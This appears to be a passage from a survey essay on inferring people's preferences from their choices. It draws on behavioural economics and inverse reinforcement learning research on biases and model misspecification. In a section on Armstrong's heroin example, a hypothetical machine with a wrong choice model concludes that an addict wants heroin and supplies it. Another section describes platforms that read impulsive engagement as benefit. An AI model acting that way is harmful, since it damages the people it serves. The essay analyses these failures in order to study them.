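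Surprise is evidence of a different kind of error. A diner who is astonished by how her fish tastes probably had a false belief about the dish. Her surprise doesn't show whether she likes it, since surprises can be pleasant. Someone who gives in to a familiar temptation, on the other hand, may not be surprised at all. An observer could use surprise to find mistaken beliefs and regret to find failures to act on correct ones.

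Both signs can mislead. Jack may regret smoking on Monday morning and regret having turned down a cigarette on Saturday night, so the observer has to decide which regret to trust. We could ask him, but he might lie or be mistaken. Armstrong considers using a database of lies and half-truths to train a machine to detect such problems, but points out that people would have to label the database. Their labels would have the same faults as other human statements.

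He therefore looks at how people decide what is irrational. They expect preferences to obey some rules of logic. For example, someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. But they don't consider it irrational to want cereal at breakfast and curry at lunch, because the time of day and a person's appetite are relevant to what that person wants. They call a change of preference irrational when they think its cause is irrelevant, so their idea of rationality depends largely on which causes they consider irrelevant.

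Armstrong illustrates this with anchoring, in which hearing an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay for something. He imagines three versions of the experiment:

| What happens before the person names a price | How Armstrong classifies the effect on the price |
|---|---|
| She hears a random number | A bias |
| The seller insults or compliments her | Somewhere in between |
| The seller insults or compliments her, and everything is broadcast to the world | Perfectly rational |

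The size of the effect could be the same in all three. Armstrong's explanation is that people have stories about themselves in which a few important emotions, such as shame and joy, explain most of what they want. Being insulted in public fits such a story, but hearing a random number does not. Small, isolated preferences also fit badly, so people tend to dismiss them as quirks or compulsions.

A reader commenting on the post applies the same idea to a standard argument for consistent preferences. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up where she started, with less money. This looks irrational, unless she enjoys swapping things and is paying for entertainment. We reject that explanation because of what we think people care about, which we can't work out from the swaps alone.

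Armstrong suggests teaching an AI to recognise the emotions and stories that people consider important before letting it interpret what they say about their values. He suspects this would be more stable than having it find its own categories in the same statements, but he reports no test. He concedes that people's stories about themselves are inconsistent, and that different cultures would resolve the inconsistencies differently. People who agree that a random number is irrelevant may still disagree about whether fear of public embarrassment is a good reason for staying in a bad job.

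### Choices made under better conditions

Economists have tried to avoid judging individual actions by asking when people choose well. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, want to find what they call normative preferences, which represent a person's real interests. These are closer to Harsanyi's informed preferences than to his actual ones, but some of the same problems, such as inattention, also obscure what a person wants now. Beshears and colleagues list five warning signs that choices are a poor guide, with examples mostly from American savings and investments:

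| Warning sign | What they report |
|---|---|
| Passive choice | At four companies, 25–43% of employees had joined the savings plan after six months when they had to sign up, and 86–96% when enrolment was automatic |
| Complexity | For every ten extra funds on a plan's menu, 1.5 to 2 percentage points fewer employees took part |
| Limited personal experience | When workers at Enron and two other bankrupt companies lost savings invested in their employers' stock, workers elsewhere did little to reduce their own holdings |
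| Marketing by others | Funds that track the same share index charge fees that differ about tenfold |
| Choices over time | People are more impatient about the near future than about the distant future, so they abandon their plans |

The figures on passive choice are especially hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply choose what they prefer. It is implausible that half or more of the employees wanted to save under one default and not under the other. But the difference does not show which default gave most of them what they wanted. Beshears and colleagues propose six methods for finding out, and recommend using them together:

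- **Estimate a complete model.** The researcher fits preferences and errors together and then states which of the estimated quantities deserve respect, perhaps attitudes to risk but not impatience. This makes the assumptions explicit, but the results may be wrong if the model is.
- **Make people decide.** One company told new employees to choose within 30 days whether to join its savings plan, and about 95% did. The share who joined was between those for the two defaults, and slightly closer to the share under automatic enrolment.
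- **Wait for experience.** New credit card holders paid four times as much in fees as experienced ones. After paying a fee, a customer was a third less likely to pay it again the next month. This suggests that most had not been happily paying for the right to be late.
- **Average over people.** Random errors tend to cancel out, but shared ones do not. Workers on average think that their employer's stock is safer than a diversified fund, so the average investment repeats their mistake.
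- **Ask them.** At one company, two-thirds of those surveyed said that they saved too little. A third of these planned to save more within two months, but almost none did.
- **Look at informed people.** Those with years of relevant training may choose better, but short lessons often change nothing. A two-page survey explaining the benefits of an employer's contributions did not persuade employees to join the plan.

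Each method relies on a judgement about which conditions improve a choice. People usually learn from experience to avoid late fees, but experience can also make a smoker dependent on cigarettes. A deadline removes the default, but it may make people decide before they have thought about the choice.

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) are more reluctant to overrule what people choose. They separate the available options from the conditions of choice that shouldn't matter to someone choosing on the person's behalf, such as which option is the default. Their basic rule, roughly, ranks x above y if the person never chooses y when x is available, under any condition the analyst counts. When the person's choices conflict, the rule leaves the options unranked.

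Suppose a worker joins her employer's savings plan when enrolment is automatic, stays out when she has to sign up, and joins when her employer requires her to choose. If an analyst counts all three choices, neither option ranks above the other. If the analyst excludes the case in which she had to sign up, joining ranks higher. Another analyst could exclude the other two cases on the grounds that her employer pressed her to join, and rank staying out higher. Under the framework, economists can make exclusions like these, but they can also demand stronger reasons for each one.

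Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that choices alone can't settle the hardest cases. In one, a person plans to wait an extra day for $110 but takes the $100 when the time comes. Counting both choices doesn't resolve the conflict between them. An observer could trust the plan because she made it away from the temptation, or the later choice on the grounds that people fully appreciate a reward only in the moment.

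An observer trying to infer preferences can usefully apply the framework to check how much the conclusion depends on excluding choices. But Bernheim and Rangel use it to define what is good for a person directly in terms of what she chooses, so they don't need the concept of a true preference underlying her errors. *Debiasing or regularisation?* distinguishes two interpretations of that concept.

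### Correcting known mistakes

When the facts are known, an observer can sometimes identify a mistake without judging the person's values or the conditions of choice. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (Köszegi and Rabin, 2008) proposes that the observer first use bets to find out what the person believes, then compare those beliefs with the true probabilities, and finally look for a theory of the person's error that also explains her other choices.

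They illustrate this with Fiona, who watches someone toss a fair coin. To find out how likely she thinks tails is, an experimenter can offer her two bets:

- if she bets on tails and is right, she wins $1 with probability 1 − r
- if she bets on heads and is right, she wins $1 with probability r

Let p be her probability for tails. She is indifferent between the bets when p(1 − r) = (1 − p)r, which simplifies to r = p. The experimenter can therefore vary r until she switches from tails to heads, and the value at which she switches is her probability for tails.

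Suppose she switches at 0.5 before seeing any tosses, at 0.55 after six heads in a row, and at 0.45 after six tails. She probably believes the gambler's fallacy, that a side that has not come up for a while is due. She might just enjoy betting on tails after a run of heads, but that is much less plausible, and Köszegi and Rabin find it "wacky".

Knowing this error makes her other choices more informative. Suppose that after six heads she would rather get blueberries on tails and huckleberries on heads than the reverse. Let b and h be the utilities of blueberries and huckleberries. The difference between the two arrangements is then

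(0.55b + 0.45h) − (0.45b + 0.55h) = 0.1(b − h)

She prefers the first arrangement, so b must be greater than h, which means she likes blueberries more. An observer who assumed she knew the coin was fair would expect her to be indifferent between the arrangements, and could learn nothing about her taste in berries from her choice.

The correction also stops the observer from misreading Fiona's attitude to risk. In another of their examples, her utility is the square root of the amount she wins. Suppose someone offers her $100 if the next toss is tails and nothing if it is heads. If she believes tails has probability p, the offer has an expected utility of 10p, so she values it as much as a certain payment of 100p² dollars. An observer who ignored the fallacy could fit her choices with a utility of xᵃ, where x is the amount won, but would need a different a for each value of p. An a of 1 means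 indifference to risk, and lower values mean more aversion to it.

| What she has just seen | Her probability for tails | What the offer is worth to her | Value of a if the observer assumes she believes 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tosses | 0.50 | $25.00 | 0.50 |
| Six heads | 0.55 | $30.25 | 0.58 |
| Six tails | 0.45 | $20.25 | 0.43 |

Her attitude to risk would seem to change with every run of heads or tails. If the observer uses her actual beliefs, a is 0.5 each time, so one preference and one error explain all three results.

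Bets can also reveal false beliefs about one's own behaviour. Köszegi and Rabin imagine a woman who can attach a small payment to either exercising or watching television, and who receives the payment only if she later chooses that option. She attaches it to exercise and then always watches television. If she would also choose in advance to have exercise as her only option, the natural explanation is that she wants to exercise and overestimates her self-control. But if she exercises some of the time, she may have placed the bet to give herself an incentive, so her beliefs are no longer clear.

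The method assumes that an investor wants money equally whether the market rises or falls. If she will be poor after a fall, she has a reason to bet on one even if she thinks it unlikely, because that is when she would need the money. Economists often object that assumptions like this go beyond what choices can show. Köszegi and Rabin reply that the standard approach also needs assumptions that choices can't test. For example, someone could refuse a painful death whenever she had the choice and still like having one imposed on her. Economists dismiss this possibility because it is absurd, not because any choice of hers could rule it out.

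A more serious difficulty is that one mistake can have several explanations. Köszegi and Rabin describe a pregnant woman who wants and expects to give birth without anaesthetic, but asks for it during labour. She may have failed to imagine the pain, in which case her later choice is the better guide to what she prefers. Or she may have lacked the self-control to carry out a plan she still endorsed, in which case the plan is the better guide. They recommend looking for other behaviour about which the two explanations predict different things.

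### Learning mistakes from tasks with known goals

The gambler's fallacy is easy to correct for because psychologists have already described it. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn errors that nobody had described in advance. In their example, a graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. An observer who allows only for random error can't tell whether he underestimated the work or had wanted to finish even later. If the observer had seen him underestimate the work on other papers that he certainly wanted to finish on time, it would be much more likely that he had underestimated this one too.

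The researchers tested the idea on simulated people moving around a grid of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which had rewards or penalties. Some of the simulated people planned perfectly. Others gave in to temptation, went out of their way to avoid it, saw only nearby rewards, or misjudged the risk of slipping off course. Each type came in two versions, with and without the random error of the Boltzmann rule. The method had two stages:

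1. Train a neural network on 7,000 grids with known rewards, until it predicts what this kind of person does when she wants given things.
2. Keep the network fixed, and find the rewards that best explain her behaviour on 1,000 new grids.

A variant had no grids with known rewards. It assumed that people are close to rational, so it began with a network trained to imitate a perfect planner and then adjusted the network and the rewards together. Shah and colleagues scored each method by the share of the available reward that a perfect planner would obtain if it planned with the inferred rewards.

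| Simulated person | Assume perfect planning | Assume the Boltzmann rule | Learn errors from known goals | Learn errors starting from perfect planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 | 67% | 80% | 90% | 86% |
| Gives in to temptation, no random error | 86% | 74% | 91% | 88% |
| Gives in to temptation, random error | 53% | 77% | 99% | 76% |
| Overconfident, random error | 7% | 84% | 79% | 86% |

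Learning the errors worked better on average than assuming them, though not for every type. The variant's average fell from 86% to 3% when the researchers removed its starting point of perfect planning. Without known goals or an assumption of near-rationality, the network had almost no way to separate wants from errors in the data.

The network also planned imprecisely. For people who planned perfectly, an exact planning algorithm obtained 98% of the reward, while the network trained on known goals obtained 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning the errors. Their results support that conclusion mainly for people who never chose at random. The exact algorithm averaged 72% over all 12 types of people, because it did badly with most of the types who sometimes chose at random. The networks date from 2019, so the size of the loss is a poor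 guide to how newer ones would perform.

The method assumes that people make the same mistakes in tasks with known and unknown goals. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people may use different rules of thumb in different areas of life. A student who underestimates how long papers take may accurately estimate how long dinner takes to cook. The experiment could not test the assumption, because each simulated person had the same bias on every grid.

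A person's errors can reveal more about her preferences than perfect choices would, if the observer knows what errors she tends to make. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with two possible rewards near a hole. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so her behaviour doesn't show which she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one. The observer must know that she is an optimist to infer her preference, because someone who doesn't mind falling in might take the same path.

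More recently, Abels and colleagues checked a method by comparing its estimates of language models' preferences with the goals in the models' instructions. Researchers could run a similar check on people by paying them to pursue particular goals, although participants may also care about finishing early or impressing the experimenter.

### What each approach needs, and what data can test

| Approach | What the observer has to supply | What data can test |
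|---|---|---|
| Charity | Standards for sensible beliefs and wants | Whether the interpretation predicts new behaviour |
| Regret and shared judgements | A rule for which statements to trust | Whether people agree, and whether their answers are stable |
| Better conditions | A list of conditions that make choices worse | Whether choices change with the conditions |
| Known mistakes | The true probabilities, and the assumption that the bet itself doesn't affect what people want | Whether the same error explains other choices |
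| Tasks with known goals | The goals, and the assumption that errors carry over | Whether learned errors predict behaviour in further tasks with known goals |

Predicting new behaviour is a limited test of a theory about someone's preferences, because a person with the opposite preferences and a reversed way of choosing would behave identically. Checking the theory against goals we already know is a stronger test. If we know that a participant wants to win money, we can reject the theory that she wants to lose it and always does the opposite of what she wants. But we have to know this from something other than her moves, and we usually rely on the common-sense assumption that people who sign up for a paid experiment want to be paid.

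The approaches that are easiest to test cover the fewest decisions. An experimenter can calculate the odds of a coin toss and set the goal of a game, but can't do either for someone deciding whether to have children. For a decision like that, the observer has to rely more on charitable interpretation, the person's regret and the conditions under which she is choosing.

Beshears and colleagues suggest that, under such uncertainty, governments should advise people only when many different measures of their preferences tend to agree, and should leave them free to ignore the advice. The agreement is more convincing when the measures have different weaknesses. If workers say they should save more, and financially trained people do save more, the two measures may agree because workers really prefer to save more, or because both groups are following what financial advisers have told them.

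## What happens when the theory of motivation is wrong

Suppose the observer of the smoker had never thought of weak self-control. The observer would then have two hypotheses, that the smoker prefers to smoke or that he prefers not to and has the self-control to act on that preference. Their priors become 0.57 and 0.43. Each evening of smoking multiplies the odds that he prefers to smoke by 9, so after five evenings they are about 79,000 to 1.

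| Evidence so far | Probability that he prefers to smoke, with all three hypotheses | The same, without weak self-control |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Five evenings of smoking | 0.57 | 0.99999 |
| Says he wishes he didn't smoke | 0.33 | 0.99997 |
| Pays for the scheme | 0.06 | 0.9997 |

His protest and his payment change the observer's mind when there are three hypotheses, but make almost no difference when there are only two. After the five evenings, he would then have to protest twelve times, with each protest counting as fresh evidence, before the observer thought he probably wanted to quit. Each further evening of smoking would cancel out more than two of those protests.

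A wrong theory of motivation is a case of misspecification, a mismatch between the assumed model of the person and the process that produced the data. More data will usually correct a bad prior, but not a theory that excludes the true explanation. Bayes' rule compares only the hypotheses on the observer's list, so as data accumulates the observer grows more confident in whichever fits best, even if they all fit poorly.

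### Mistakes about actions, knowledge and plans

In a post for the AI Alignment Forum's sequence on value learning, Steinhardt and Evans describe three things an observer can get wrong about a person, one of which is what she was able to do. If the observer wrongly thinks she could have taken an action, she will seem to dislike it. It can also be unclear what counts as an action. If someone attacks a pilot and he hits back by reflex, it is unclear whether software that labels the video should treat the pilot's blow as evidence of what he values.

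The theory can also be wrong about what a person knew. Someone who walks to a café without knowing it has closed may seem to have wanted a walk. Someone who takes a drug that doesn't work may believe it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want its side effects. Someone who keeps resetting his passwords because he forgets them may seem to enjoy resetting them.

The third thing a theory of motivation can get wrong is what the person was planning. Steinhardt and Evans simulated a woman who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and does it on the last day. Doing the work has a utility of −1 for her, and the observer has to infer how much she values finishing. Finishing earlier is slightly better, so a perfectly rational person would do the task on the first day or never. They compared an observer who allows only for random error with one who also allows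 for hyperbolic discounting, the kind of impatience that makes people abandon their plans.

After she had waited six days, the first observer was very confident that she didn't care about the task. When she finished it on the ninth day, it attributed the whole sequence to random error, and its estimate of how much she cared returned to roughly where it had started. The second observer never became confident that she didn't care.

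Long plans also make it harder to notice that a theory is wrong. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A theory that she enjoys boring tasks predicts her behaviour correctly on 99 days. A theory that includes the goal could predict all 100 days correctly, but if it is slightly wrong about how she pursues the goal, it might predict only 98. An observer who picks the theory that predicts more days correctly will then expect her to continue the boring task even when somebody offers her a shortcut to the goal.

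Such plans are hard to find in the data companies usually hold, which are mostly short records of many people. Steinhardt and Evans compare these to opinion polls that question different voters each time. If a candidate's support rises by 2 points after a speech, the polls can't show whether 2% of voters switched to her, or 6% switched to her and 4% away from her. Some companies follow the same users for years, but only online, so they may see a student reading course notes every night but never see the exam.

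### Which errors are harmless

No choice model is exactly right, so it matters which errors an observer can tolerate. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) analyzes this for observers with unlimited data, using two standards. Under the weaker standard, the inferred and true reward functions only have to have the same best course of action. Under the stricter one, they have to rank all possible courses of action in the same order. The results below are for an observer who assumes the Boltzmann rule.

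| What the observer gets wrong | Best course of action | Full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| How precisely the person chooses | Safe | Safe |
| The pattern of her errors, if the best action is still her most common one | Safe | Not safe |
| The pattern of her errors, if a worse action is her most common one | Not safe | Not safe |
| How much she discounts the future | Not safe | Not safe |
| How likely her actions are to have each result | Not safe | Not safe |

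"Not safe" means the observer has no guarantee. A wrong precision is harmless here because it only changes the scale of the utilities. The result in the second row holds only if the person takes every action at least occasionally. The third row covers the reluctant smoker, who most often takes the action he would rather not take. An observer who assumes perfect choice is worse off, since that model tolerates no errors.

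The last two rows are the most surprising, because researchers often choose a discount factor for convenience. In 2022, Skalse and Abate expected that a discount factor close to the true one would lead to a reward function close to the true one. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they proved that there is no such guarantee, however small the error in the discount factor.

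They explain the reason with a choice between going somewhere directly and stopping on the way. Suppose that going directly is worth 0 and the person always does it. The stop brings one reward on the first step and another on the second, so with discount factor δ it is worth the first reward plus δ times the second. The numbers are invented.

| Rewards for the two steps of the detour | Worth at δ = 0.90 | Worth at δ = 0.91 |
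|---|---|---|
| −5, then 0 | −5 | −5 |
| −905, then 1,000 | −5 | +5 |

An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.90 can't tell these reward functions apart, since both make the detour worth −5. But if her true discount factor is 0.91, the second function implies that she would be better off making the stop, so an observer who settled on that function would recommend the opposite of what she does. Small mistakes about the probability of each result have a similar effect, as with the restaurant that began to serve fish more often.

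Skalse and Abate measure the error in the inferred reward function on a scale where 0 means that two reward functions rank all courses of action identically, 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 means that they are unrelated. If there is any error in the discount factor, they cannot guarantee a score below 0.5. Small errors in the observed behaviour can be even worse. If someone chooses tea 50.1% of the time, an error of 0.2 percentage points is enough to reverse her apparent preference. Assuming that people's rewards are large does not help, because most of a large reward may consist of parts that cancel out and leave behaviour unchanged.

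These theorems concern the worst case, so one bad example is enough to rule out a guarantee. The example above needs rewards of about a thousand that almost exactly cancel, which few people would find plausible. Skalse and Abate note that an observer with good reason to exclude such reward functions might avoid the problem. For instance, if only one step in the environment carries any reward, a wrong discount factor does no harm. But this approach relies on the true reward function not being among those excluded.

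### How much damage errors do in practice

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a more accurate model of people reliably leads to more accurate inferences. They first proved that it need not. When people choose from a continuous range of actions, one can construct, for any set of observations, a person who is almost identical to the assumed model but whose true reward function is very far from the inferred one. This person's behaviour differs from the model only at the exact actions the observer saw. Hong and colleagues consider this too contrived to be likely.

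They then proved a more encouraging result. Let θ be the numbers that define the true reward function, and θ′ the observer's estimate of them. Under certain conditions,

average of (θ′ − θ)² ≤ (2/c) × D

where D measures how badly the assumed model predicts the person's actual choices, and c is a positive constant. Halving D therefore halves the limit on the error. The main condition is roughly that raising the reward of an option never makes a person less inclined to choose it. If she already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better shouldn't turn her to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that breaks the condition, but thought that many natural biases would satisfy it.

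They also derived limits on D for particular biases, though these limits can be very loose. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91, their formula allows D to be as large as 4.4. D is about that large when an observer expects someone to choose an option 1% of the time and she chooses it 99% of the time.

Their experiments were more reassuring than this formula. In both grid worlds and Lunar Lander, a game in which players steer a spacecraft onto a landing pad, small errors in the assumed model led to small errors in the inferred reward. In the three grid worlds, a simulated person could stop at a nearby square worth 1 or travel past lava to a goal worth more, and the observer had to infer the goal's value. Her moves went in the wrong direction 30% of the time. Some simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping, and others were too impatient.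 In Lunar Lander, the observer had to infer the position of the pad from how simulated players flew. Some players misjudged the power of the engines, and others were still learning.

The researchers then collected flights from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching a pad off to one side. They trained a program to imitate these flights and tested observers whose models of the pilot ranged from near-perfect play to the imitation. Observers located the pad better the closer their model was to the imitation.

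Skalse and Abate object that the encouraging theorem assumes a single reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true, and that it measures error by the distance between numbers. Two reward functions can be close by that measure yet rank everything in opposite orders. I think both sets of results can be right, because they describe different problems. When the only unknown is the position of a landing pad, the inferred reward function cannot include large rewards that cancel out. An observer inferring what someone wants from life has far more unknowns, so the experiments are weak evidence about that kind of inference.

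### When a bias makes behaviour more informative

The optimist who heads for the larger reward despite the hole reveals more than a rational person would. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan tested how common this is in 20 randomly generated environments, each with ten situations and two actions. Three situations carried rewards, each with four possible values, which gave 64 possible reward functions. Simulated people with different biases took 3, 15 or 30 steps, and an observer who knew the bias applied Bayes' rule exactly.

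With enough data, every type of bias had at least one setting that was more informative to the observer than perfect rationality, except a bias in how people perceive gains and losses. Optimism was the most informative.

The reason is clearer in a simulated driving task, where a driver had to merge into traffic and an observer had to infer which of four reward functions she had, starting from a probability of 25% for each. Drivers who planned far ahead merged similarly whatever they wanted. Short-sighted drivers who cared a lot about speed tried to overtake by going off the road, while other short-sighted drivers merged. The table converts the researchers' scores into the probability that the observer typically gave to the true reward function.

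| How many steps the driver planned ahead | Probability given to the true reward function |
|---|---|
| 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 44% |
| 7 | 25% |

The observer learned almost nothing from the most far-sighted drivers, but the advantage of observing short-sighted ones depends on knowing their bias. When the observer wrongly assumed the Boltzmann rule, the results could be worse than with no inference at all. In one grid world, a short-sighted person takes a nearby reward because she can't see a better one further away. An observer who assumes that she has seen both concludes that the distant reward can't be much better. It would have been safer for the observer to keep its prior.

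The observer's model didn't have to be perfect, though. Assuming the right kind of bias with the wrong strength, or mistaking one form of short-sightedness for another, was often much better than assuming the Boltzmann rule. These results are more encouraging than the theorems, perhaps because randomly generated environments rarely contain the worst case.

These experiments date from 2021 and 2022 and mostly used small artificial worlds. The 2026 study of language models by Abels and colleagues is consistent with their results, since assuming almost perfect planning made its predictions worse. Language models tend to assume that people are more rational than people really are, so an assistant built on one may start with this kind of error.

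### Platforms that read impulse as preference

Online platforms routinely treat the time people spend on a service as a sign that they value it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that wants to give its users what they value but can observe only their engagement. The users have inconsistent preferences, so they sometimes do things in the moment that they don't want on the whole.

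A simplified example with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. A woman decides calmly whether to open an app. The first post is worth 4 to her. After each post, she scrolls on by impulse with probability p, and each further post is worth −1 because she has better things to do. On average, she sees 1/(1 − p) posts per visit, and a visit is worth 4 − p/(1 − p) to her.

| Version of the app | p | Posts per visit | Worth of a visit to her |
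|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 2 | 3 |
| More tempting | 0.75 | 4 | 1 |
| More tempting still | 0.90 | 10 | −5 |
| More useful, so that further posts are worth +1 | 0.75 | 4 | 7 |

A platform that counts posts can't tell the second version from the fourth, but one makes her worse off and the other better off. The platform would also have no warning before the third version, because each increase in temptation raises engagement until a visit is no longer worth making. If she foresees this, she stops opening the app.

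In Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's model, users can have long sessions but get very little out of them, and changes to the content can steadily raise engagement until users suddenly quit "cold turkey". Whether more engagement is good for users depends on how the content changes. The model shows that a platform can mistake engagement for benefit without any bad intentions, but not how often real platforms do. Quitting is also a late and unreliable warning, because it depends on people foreseeing their own behaviour. In the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues, participants failed to foresee about a quarter of their temptation.

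### A system that acts on its inference

The platform misreads its users and changes what they do next. The machine in Armstrong's heroin example, from *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?*, does both. It treats a man's requests for more heroin as evidence that he wants it.

In an assistance game (earlier called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning), estimating the person's preferences and deciding how to act are one problem. The machine searches for the plan with the highest expected reward under its prior, accounting for what it will learn along the way. Rohin Shah replied to Armstrong that such a machine cannot expect its own beliefs to move in a chosen direction.

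Suppose it gives a probability of 0.05 that a man would like heroin. It assumes that people who try heroin ask for more with probability 0.95 if they like it and 0.05 if they don't. It therefore expects him to ask with probability 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095. A request would raise the probability that he likes heroin to 0.5, and no request would lower it to about 0.003. The average of the two, weighted by how likely they are, is

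0.095 × 0.5 + 0.905 × 0.003 ≈ 0.05

So the machine expects to gain nothing by misleading itself. But suppose 95% of people who try heroin actually ask for more whether they like it or not. Then the probability will nearly always rise to 0.5 after the first request and to 0.95 after the second. This can happen even though, as Shah's argument shows, the machine wouldn't expect it.

Armstrong replied that a machine able to predict the request would not need to experiment. It might learn from medical records that 95% of people who try heroin ask for more. Under its assumption, this could be true only if everyone liked heroin. It would then hand out heroin and conclude that this was right, because it had reasoned consistently from a false assumption.

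The remedy is a better choice model. If the machine's model accounts for the fact that addicted people ask for more whether or not they like it, a request is not evidence either way, and the probability stays at 0.05.

In the assistance games Shah describes, a person's reward function stays fixed, so he either wants heroin from the start or never does. Shah accepts that a real person might come to want it, and says it is unclear what the machine would do then. Another commenter points out that a machine can injure someone so badly that his behaviour no longer reflects his values, even if he had acted perfectly on them until then. The machine would therefore need limits on its actions before it knew what he wanted. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning work on such limits for simpler tasks, such as moving a robotic arm without breaking anything.

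### Checking the theory

Researchers can test a method by simulating people with known preferences and checking whether the method recovers those preferences. They can't directly run this test on real people, whose true preferences aren't known. *Human irrationality* explains that researchers who asked people for their true reward functions would have to interpret the answers, and if they were wrong about people's biases, they would misread the answers too.

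Simulating people who fit a rival theory tests a method better than simulating people who behave exactly as the method assumes, which makes the test too easy. For example, an observer could simulate a thousand reluctant smokers with weak self-control, then apply a theory whose only two hypotheses leave out such people. The observer would conclude that practically all of them prefer to smoke. This shows how much harm the omission would do if such people exist, but real data are needed to show whether they do.

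The observer can also check a theory by comparing its predictions with what people go on to do. After the man has smoked on five evenings, the theory without weak self-control gives a probability of only 0.3 × 0.05, or 1.5%, that he will both say he wishes he didn't smoke and pay for the scheme. The full theory gives about 15%. One man could be an exception, but if 15 of 100 similar smokers did both, the observer would have good reason to doubt the first theory, even though it would still lead to almost certain conclusions about each man's preferences.

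Average accuracy can hide failures like this, as it did in the case of the 99 boring days. Steinhardt and Evans suggest concentrating on the predictions most closely tied to what a person wants, such as whether she would take a shortcut. This approach can still fail, as in their example of a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks or sure that he would relapse. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behaviour well in many situations but may still be false. They mention a possible solution, which is to give more weight to choices people make after long thought, expert advice or a trial period, but they say that turning this into a safe and practical algorithm is still difficult.

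The observer can also consider rival theories from the start, as Evans and colleagues did with naive and sophisticated planners. Even a small prior can be enough for later evidence to make a theory plausible, but a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the person does. If the observer of the smoker had given weak self-control a probability of only 1%, and left the probability that he prefers to smoke at 40%, the five evenings, the protest and the payment would have raised the probability of weak self-control to 35%.

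But an observer can list only the explanations that somebody has thought of. A longer list is also more likely to contain explanations that the available data can't tell apart, as with the contented and the reluctant smoker before either has spoken.

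## Whether people have settled preferences to recover

An observer who infers a person's preferences assumes that they exist before anyone observes her and help cause what she does and says. The shoppers who chose among identical stockings don't fit this assumption well, because they seem to have formed their preference at the table. If people often form preferences while choosing, the question of what they preferred beforehand may have no answer.

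### Prices that depend on the question

In 1990, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler asked students to value coffee mugs. They gave some students a mug and asked at which prices they would sell it, and asked others to choose between a mug and the same amounts of money. Both groups were choosing between leaving with a mug and leaving with money, but the median value was $7.12 among the sellers and $3.12 among the choosers. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, accept that the gap seems irrational, but point out that we can't infer from it whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

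Suppose an observer treats each figure as a settled value U plus an effect of the question:

7.12 = U + effect of being asked to sell

3.12 = U + effect of being asked to choose

These are two equations with three unknowns, so U could be $3.12, $5, $7.12 or any other amount. This is the familiar problem that the data fit many answers. The new objection is that U may not stand for anything in the students' heads.

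Later experiments suggest that confusion about the task explains some results of this kind. In 2005, Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler found no significant gap between buying and selling prices for mugs after training participants in the pricing procedure and giving them paid practice. In 2011, Andrea Isoni, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden repeated the experiment and again found no significant gap for mugs, but found one for lottery tickets.

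In 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec reported that a random number could influence how much people would pay for a product. They asked 55 business students to treat the last two digits of their social security numbers as a price in dollars, and to say whether they would pay it for each of six products. The students then named the most they would pay, knowing that they might have to buy. Those with digits in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth. Yet over 95% of the students offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more for the better of two wines. Ariely and colleagues called this pattern coherent arbitrariness. An observer who saw only one student's prices could easily fit a utility function to them, and would see no sign that a random number had helped to set their level.

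Attempts to repeat these findings have had mixed results. Oscar Bergman and colleagues found a similar effect among Swedish students in 2010. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found only very weak effects on the prices of ordinary goods and lotteries in 2012. In 2014, Maniadis and two other colleagues repeated an experiment from the 2003 paper in which people named a price for listening to an annoying noise, and found a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. Irrelevant numbers probably do influence what people will pay, but a threefold difference is unlikely to be typical.

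Moods and appetites can have a similar influence. Infante and colleagues describe a 1998 study by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, who asked people at work to choose a free snack for delivery a week later. People asked in the late afternoon, when most were hungrier, were more likely to choose an unhealthy snack than people asked after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same.

People may still have some settled preferences. The students agreed that the keyboard was worth more than the trackball, and Infante and colleagues accept that people want to pay less for the same electricity, so a customer who picks a more expensive tariff has made a mistake. The evidence counts mainly against people having an exact price in mind or a settled preference in close trade-offs, such as health against pleasure.

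### A rational agent inside a psychological shell

Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who popularised "nudging" people towards better choices, imagine a cafeteria where customers tend to take whatever food is at the front. The director has to put something there. Sunstein and Thaler advise her to make the customers better off "as judged by themselves". They describe bad decisions as ones that people wouldn't have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

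Infante and colleagues call this approach preference purification, because it tries to remove the errors from a person's choices and keep the preferences. They object to it as follows:

1. The customers' choices depend on where the food is, so their choices alone can't tell the director what to put at the front.
2. She therefore has to work out what each customer would choose without any errors of reasoning.
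3. This helps her only if the error-free choices do not also depend on where the food is.
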